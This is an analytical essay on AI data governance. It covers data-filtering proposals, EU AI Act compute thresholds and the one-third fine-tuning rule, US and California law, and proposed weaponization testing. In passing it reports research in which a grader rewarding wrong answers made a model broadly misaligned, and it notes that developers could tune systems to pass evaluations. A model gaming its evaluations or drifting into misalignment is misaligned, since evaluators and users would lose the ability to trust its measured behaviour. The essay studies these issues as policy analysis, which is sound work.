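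The provenance records look more useful now than they did in 2024. The paper's proposal does not include the name of the model that generated a source, but this would be simple to add, and a developer could then avoid fine-tuning on text from a suspect model with the same base. The ranking should work reasonably well for retrieval. I doubt it would help much with derivation, since any sensible ranking would put both textbooks at the bottom.

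Documentation also depends on honesty. A developer can describe its own purchases accurately and still pass on a supplier's false description, and disclosure laws don't remove that problem.

### The fluency-correctness curve

The remaining proposal is a way to tell whether data or size is limiting a model's performance. Gupta and colleagues suppose that a model first acquires fluency, which means producing output in the right form, such as grammatical sentences or plausibly shaped boxes around objects. At this stage, adding parameters helps most. Once the model is fluent enough, they expect better data to improve correctness more than additional parameters would. One could plot a model's fluency against its correctness on each task, then use the results to judge its risks and choose between cutting parameters and pruning data.

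The idea fits the ImageNet experiments described earlier, in which extra training images helped a model more than tripling its parameters did. It fits less well with research the paper cites, which found that the best model size and dataset size grow in equal proportion as compute increases. But that finding concerns overall prediction error, so a model could still reach a point on a particular task where size hardly matters.

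Measuring fluency and correctness separately would be difficult. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a question about what Saturn's rings are made of. They treat "rock, water" as an unreliable or incorrect answer and prefer two full sentences about ice and rock. But the short answer is more or less right, and its main fault is brevity. They concede that fluency and correctness are not independent.

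A developer would also need to train related models at several sizes and on several versions of the data. Four sizes and four datasets would require 16 training runs, and removing data for a different risky topic could require more. Small models would be cheaper to train, but someone would have to show that their results predict those of large ones. In September 2024 the framework was "under development". No finished version seems to have appeared by December 2026, and a regulator cannot use the framework until one does.

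### The two assumptions

Gupta and colleagues name two assumptions and say that their work would need revisiting if progress overtook them. The first is that powerful models cannot reason without memorising some information. The second is that dataset distillation is still a long way off. This means shrinking a dataset to the few examples a model needs to reach a given standard, and in the extreme case learning general knowledge from no data at all. (Researchers also use "distillation" for training a student on a teacher's output, as in subliminal learning.)

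Neither assumption has clearly failed, partly because the paper sets extreme conditions for failure. All the models in the experiments above learned from huge datasets first. However, the proposals rely on the stronger assumption that an inspector can find the source of a dangerous ability or tendency in the data. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data both give reason to doubt this.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and a grader scores them. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini this way in four subjects, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and found significant misalignment in many cases. An inspector who read the data before training would have found questions but no bad answers. Gupta and coauthors' broad definition of data could be stretched to include a score, but none of their four proposals involves examining the grader.

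Synthetic data, meaning data that models generate, can teach a skill without containing examples of it. Dubiński and colleagues needed 39,600 labelled examples to train the letter-counting teacher, but the student improved without seeing any. When they tried to pass on a skill that the student lacked entirely, predicting the output of an arbitrary mathematical function, text alone taught it only the format of the answers. When the student also received the teacher's token probabilities, it could explain 38% of the variation in the function's output, compared with 92% for the teacher. Developers therefore cannot yet use innocuous text to teach a model any skill they choose, but they may pass on more than they intend.

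In *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, Thakur and Hausenloy worry that synthetic data could undermine both data governance and compute governance. They also see uses for it, such as training models to withstand attacks and reinforcing desired values.

### Why data is hard to regulate

Hausenloy and colleagues support data governance but explain more explicitly than Gupta and his coauthors why it is difficult. Any number of people can use the same dataset at once, and it is often impossible to stop others from using it. Datasets are also easy to copy and disguise. Computer chips have none of these properties, which is a large part of why regulating compute is appealing.

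Gupta and coauthors would place duties on everyone who handles data, including people who never train a model. They make five main recommendations. Publishers could plant canary tokens, unique strings that would reveal unauthorised use if a model repeated them. Developers would filter data for both pre-training and later training. Developers and data vendors would have to report on their datasets. Datasets and the algorithms that generate them would have better security. Vendors would also have to check who their customers are, as banks do.

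The checks on customers address a gap in the Berkeley paper, whose proposals mostly depend on developers being willing to clean and document their own data. Somebody building a small dangerous model on purpose would do neither, but might need to buy specialised data. The checks would only work for data that is on sale, but Zhousidun, the warship dataset, was on a public website.

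## How US and EU rules treat compute and data

Some of what Gupta and coauthors wanted was already law when they published. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires developers to document their training data even for models trained with well below 10^25 FLOP. The 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold for one kind of data. But neither did much about people who fine-tune an existing model on a small, dangerous dataset.

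### The European threshold

Under the EU AI Act, training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it has high-impact capabilities. In an explanatory note to the Act (*Recital 111*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), the drafters describe training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and ask for benchmarks to supplement it. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" in its 2025 guidelines, but uses it because developers can estimate it easily.

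A developer that expects to pass the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission advises the developer to support that argument with test results and details of how it selected and processed its data. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a highly capable model safe enough to exclude from the class. Filtering dangerous biology from the training data probably wouldn't get a large model excluded either, since the model would be about as capable at everything else.

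The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. As listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include the "quality or size of the data set", test results, the tools a model can use, its number of users, and the type of its inputs and outputs, such as biological sequences. So the Commission could, in principle, designate a fairly small model because of unusual data.

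The European Commission would have trouble using Annex XIII of the EU AI Act to designate most of the models that worry Gupta and his coauthors as posing systemic risk. The annex applies only to general-purpose models, which rules out a warship detector. A model's capabilities or impact must also be equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a small language model with a single dangerous skill would probably not qualify. The Commission's examples of models outside the rules for general-purpose AI include a weather model and a speech transcriber. Each was trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Commission's indicative figure for a general-purpose model, but can do only a narrow set of tasks.

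The 10^25 threshold hasn't changed, despite pressure to raise it. In July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to spare local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026). EU legislators then amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted on 29 May 2026, according to a later update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) page. The amendments kept the threshold at 10^25, as shown in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

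France and Germany wanted to raise the compute threshold. But if developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability, a regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering models with that ability. Raising it makes sense only if the aim is to identify the current leading models. That is the Act's aim, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission does not interpret this as a fixed level. A model could therefore leave the class because newer models had overtaken it, even though it remained just as useful to someone planning an attack.

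### What European developers must disclose

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including information about their training data. According to the European Commission, they must also tell companies that build on a model what type of data it was trained on, where the data came from and how it was curated. These disclosures are similar to the provenance cards that Gupta and colleagues proposed a few weeks after the Act came into force.

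In the EU, providers must publish a summary of the content used to train their models. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the other documentation requirements unless their models pose systemic risk. They must still publish the summary because, the European Commission reasons, releasing a model's parameters may reveal little about its training data.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. They can leave gaps in the summary if the information no longer exists or would be too burdensome to recover, provided they explain why.

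The guidelines present the summary mainly as a way to deal with copyright. A publisher might learn from it that a developer had copied its website. The summary is much less likely to reveal a few hazardous virology papers among billions of documents, and the Act does not require most providers to look for them.

### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, the Commission counts a change as significant if it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

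Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size and cost of Llama-3-70B. Its training compute is

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. Fine-tuning the whole model on 10 million tokens takes

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP,

which is 500,000 times too little to meet the criterion. To reach it, the modifier would need 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original amount.

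The attempt by O'Brien and colleagues to restore dangerous biology knowledge to their filtered models would also have fallen far below the threshold of a third of the original training compute. They used 305 million tokens on models originally trained on 550 billion, about 600 times too few. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission sets the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model at a third of 10^23 FLOP, which is still nearly 8,000 times the compute needed for the 10-million-token example.

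The Commission reasonably wants to spare the many companies that adapt models for their own use, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its compute threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to include fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would bring in a shop that fine-tunes a chatbot on its old customer emails. The case for looking at data is strongest here, because the shop would use the same compute as someone fine-tuning the same model on the same amount of weapons research, and no compute threshold could distinguish them.

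Under the guidelines, a small modification could still count if it causes a significant change in risk, which is the underlying test. The guidelines also do not bind the EU's Court of Justice. But the European Commission tells developers in its FAQ that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and gives the one-third figure as the specific condition, so few readers would expect a short fine-tuning run to count.

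Responsibility may fall on the original developer instead. Providers of models with systemic risk have to assess the risks throughout a model's life. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by saying that these providers cannot reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications, which suggests that it expects them to anticipate the effects of smaller ones. However, the 70-billion-parameter model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Unless the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk, neither its developer nor the person who fine-tunes it has this duty.

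Modifiers who meet the criterion have to document only their changes, including the new training data. A regulator would also find this information useful for a short, dangerous fine-tuning run, but the rule requires it only for very long runs.

Synthetic data creates another gap. When developers count operations towards 10^25, they must include those spent generating private synthetic data. If they generate 100 samples and train on the best 10, all 100 count. But they need not include the training of the teacher model that wrote the samples. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters, trained with 10^26 FLOP, writes 10 billion tokens for a smaller student. At about two operations per parameter for each token, the writing adds

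2 × 10^12 × 10^10 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP

to the student's total, or one five-thousandth of what it took to train the teacher. If the data is publicly accessible, it adds nothing. A developer can therefore benefit from a very large model's abilities while reporting a small fraction of the compute behind them.

### Federal rules in the United States

The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 (2023) came closer to the data-centric approach of Gupta and his coauthors. Its reporting threshold depended partly on the content of the training data, falling from 10^26 to 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

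The exception was still narrow. Biological sequences are strings such as the letters of a genome, so a language model that learned about viruses from scientific papers would not have qualified. A model trained on a mixture with a small share of sequences would not have qualified either. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered models learned dangerous biology from text with about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the lower threshold. The exception ended with the rest of the order in January 2025.

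In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 introduced a category of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service describes its approach as voluntary national security oversight that stops short of formal licensing. The government can get access to a model up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, so outsiders can't easily tell how much weight compute, data or test results carry in choosing which models to review.

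### California's two approaches

Governor Gavin Newsom did not cite the Berkeley paper when he vetoed SB 1047, but his reasons resembled its main objection. In his veto message he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data.

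A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which still relies on compute. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not address the smaller, specialised models Newsom had warned about, though its thresholds may be a sensible way to focus on a few powerful companies.

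California also has a training-data law, AB 2013, which Newsom signed the day before he vetoed SB 1047. Legislators had passed it in August 2024, so the Berkeley paper can't have inspired it. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to publish a summary of their datasets. It covers topics such as where the data came from, how it was cleaned, whether it includes personal information, and how it serves the system's intended purpose.

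California's AB 2013 has no compute threshold, and it applies to people whose fine-tuning materially changes what a system does or how well it performs. Someone who spent 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP on a 70-billion-parameter model and offered the result to the public could therefore have to provide a data summary in California but have no obligations under the EU's rules for providers. The Californian law only requires disclosure, so developers don't have to search for hazardous material, remove it or test what the model learned. The law doesn't cover object detectors like the one trained on Zhousidun, because they don't generate content, and it exempts military systems supplied only to the federal government.

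### Matching data to use

Andrew Reddie, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, soon shifted his focus from what data contains to whether it suits a particular job. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue that a small AI model in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a large one in a laboratory. They compare this to teenagers driving small Fiats at 90 miles an hour, who are more dangerous than careful drivers going slowly in a large, more powerful pickup truck.

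Developers would disclose which subjects their data covers, where it came from, how old it is, and how the model scores on standard measures of bias. An industry body, like the one that sets age ratings for American video games, or the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could then rate the model for particular uses. A model trained mostly on English-language medical papers from North American hospitals might get a poor rating for analysing records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. Ratings would expire sooner in fields where information goes out of date quickly.

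Frazier and Reddie would keep compute as a possible trigger for closer scrutiny of training data and intended uses, but not as the main basis for regulation. This is compatible with Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as an initial filter.

Their scheme is better suited to models that perform poorly than to models that are good at something harmful. A model trained on virology to make viruses more dangerous has data that fits its purpose, and its developer is unlikely to declare that purpose. Frazier and Reddie argue that fine-tuning adjusts surface behaviour and can't fully correct a poor choice of original data, which may be true of the medical example. But Wang and colleagues needed only 6,000 bad answers to make a model misbehave across many subjects, so a rating based on the original data could quickly become misleading.

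Gupta and coauthors also misdescribe the EU's rules when they write that the AI Act uses compute to designate general-purpose systems as "high-risk". The Act's term for those models is "systemic risk". High-risk systems are a separate category that depends mostly on use, such as serving as a safety component in a product. European legislators had thus already adopted a form of context-based regulation. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, Xinhua reported.

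Frazier and Reddie admit that the ratings would need substantial investment, expert staff and auditors. Disclosure raises questions about trade secrets, intellectual property and antitrust law, and gathering sensitive information about many models in one place could help people misuse the models. They think these problems deserve more study but don't justify abandoning the ratings.

### Defining weaponization

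In January 2026 Gupta and Reddie turned to American export controls, arguing that the government never defined the harm it was trying to prevent, so limiting compute gradually became the goal. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework restricting exports of advanced chips and model parameters. Within four months it announced it would withdraw the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the administration allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200-class chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie think a clear definition of weaponization would have forced officials to discuss actual threats before relaxing the controls.

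It might have improved the debate, but a president who wants to loosen controls can discard a definition as easily as a threshold. The 2023 executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model named specific dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the next president revoked the order on his first day in office.

Gupta and Reddie define an AI system as weaponized if someone deliberately uses it to do harm, or if it already has the "objective immediate capability" to do so. The harm can be physical, digital or psychological. Giving one side an asymmetric advantage in a conflict also counts, as does substantial help towards any of these effects. Because capability alone is enough, a system that can design new pathogens counts as weaponized whatever its developer intended. A small model that performs well at a dangerous task also counts, but a large model with no credible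 route to misuse does not. Gupta and Reddie take this approach from international humanitarian law, under which governments review new weapons for their effects and expected use as well as their physical design.

The definition is broad enough to include a general-purpose model that can write working exploits, even if nearly all its users are fixing their own software. Gupta and Reddie narrow it by requiring that the harm be immediate or achievable with "low-resource modifications". They exclude a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets, but they give no figure for how much retraining is substantial. The European one-third rule shows how badly such a threshold can work when a regulator bases it on compute alone.

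### Testing what systems can do

Gupta and Reddie want regulators to test dangerous abilities directly. In a chemical weapons test, a system would have to design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make one, not just describe a known nerve agent. A cyber test would measure how often, and how fast, a model produces working exploits in an isolated environment. A military test might measure how well a system finds targets when its sensors are degraded. Each test would specify the data, scoring, operating conditions and hardware.

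They contrast this with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the multiple-choice benchmark that supplied the biology questions for O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments. A model can pass such a test without being able to plan the laboratory work.

The tests would run continuously and cover data, algorithms and computing hardware together. Chip makers seeking an export licence would lend new hardware to the evaluators, and companies with large proprietary datasets for generative AI would supply a representative subset. Academics and other trusted researchers would use this hardware and data to build the most capable systems they could. CAISI would run the tests in a secure facility belonging to the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing. If the researchers achieved a dangerous capability with mid-range chips, the Commerce Department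 would have to update its thresholds.

This is a considerable change from the 2024 paper, in which an inspector would look through a dataset for sensitive material and estimate what a model might retrieve or derive from it. Researchers would instead train a system on a sample of the data and test it. These tests could detect a derived ability that no document contains, or a tendency passed on through harmless-looking text, without anyone having to trace it to its source. But the evidence would come only after someone had built a dangerous system, and the evaluators would have to build some of these systems themselves.

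The representative subset is a weak point. Gupta and his coauthors stressed in 2024 that a few documents among billions can matter. If a dataset contains 100 hazardous documents, a random 1% sample will contain one of them on average, and a system trained on the sample could look much safer than one trained on the full dataset. To avoid this, evaluators would first have to search the full dataset for hazardous material, which brings back the inspection problem.

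Updating chip thresholds could also lead to impractical controls. Gupta and Reddie write that Ukraine runs military models on small Jetson Orin computers. If tests confirmed that such hardware was enough, the government would have to either restrict very common devices or accept that chip controls can't prevent this use.

Gupta and Reddie also acknowledge that a central testing facility could become a bottleneck that favours companies with privileged access, that developers could tune their systems to the tests, and that the choice of tests could reflect a narrow, state-centred idea of security that neglects harm to civilians. They propose keeping evaluators independent of AI companies, publishing how the tests work as far as security allows, and letting outside researchers and civil society challenge them. These measures should make the tests harder for companies to shape, but they wouldn't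 give evaluators access to a foreign military's model or the data behind it.
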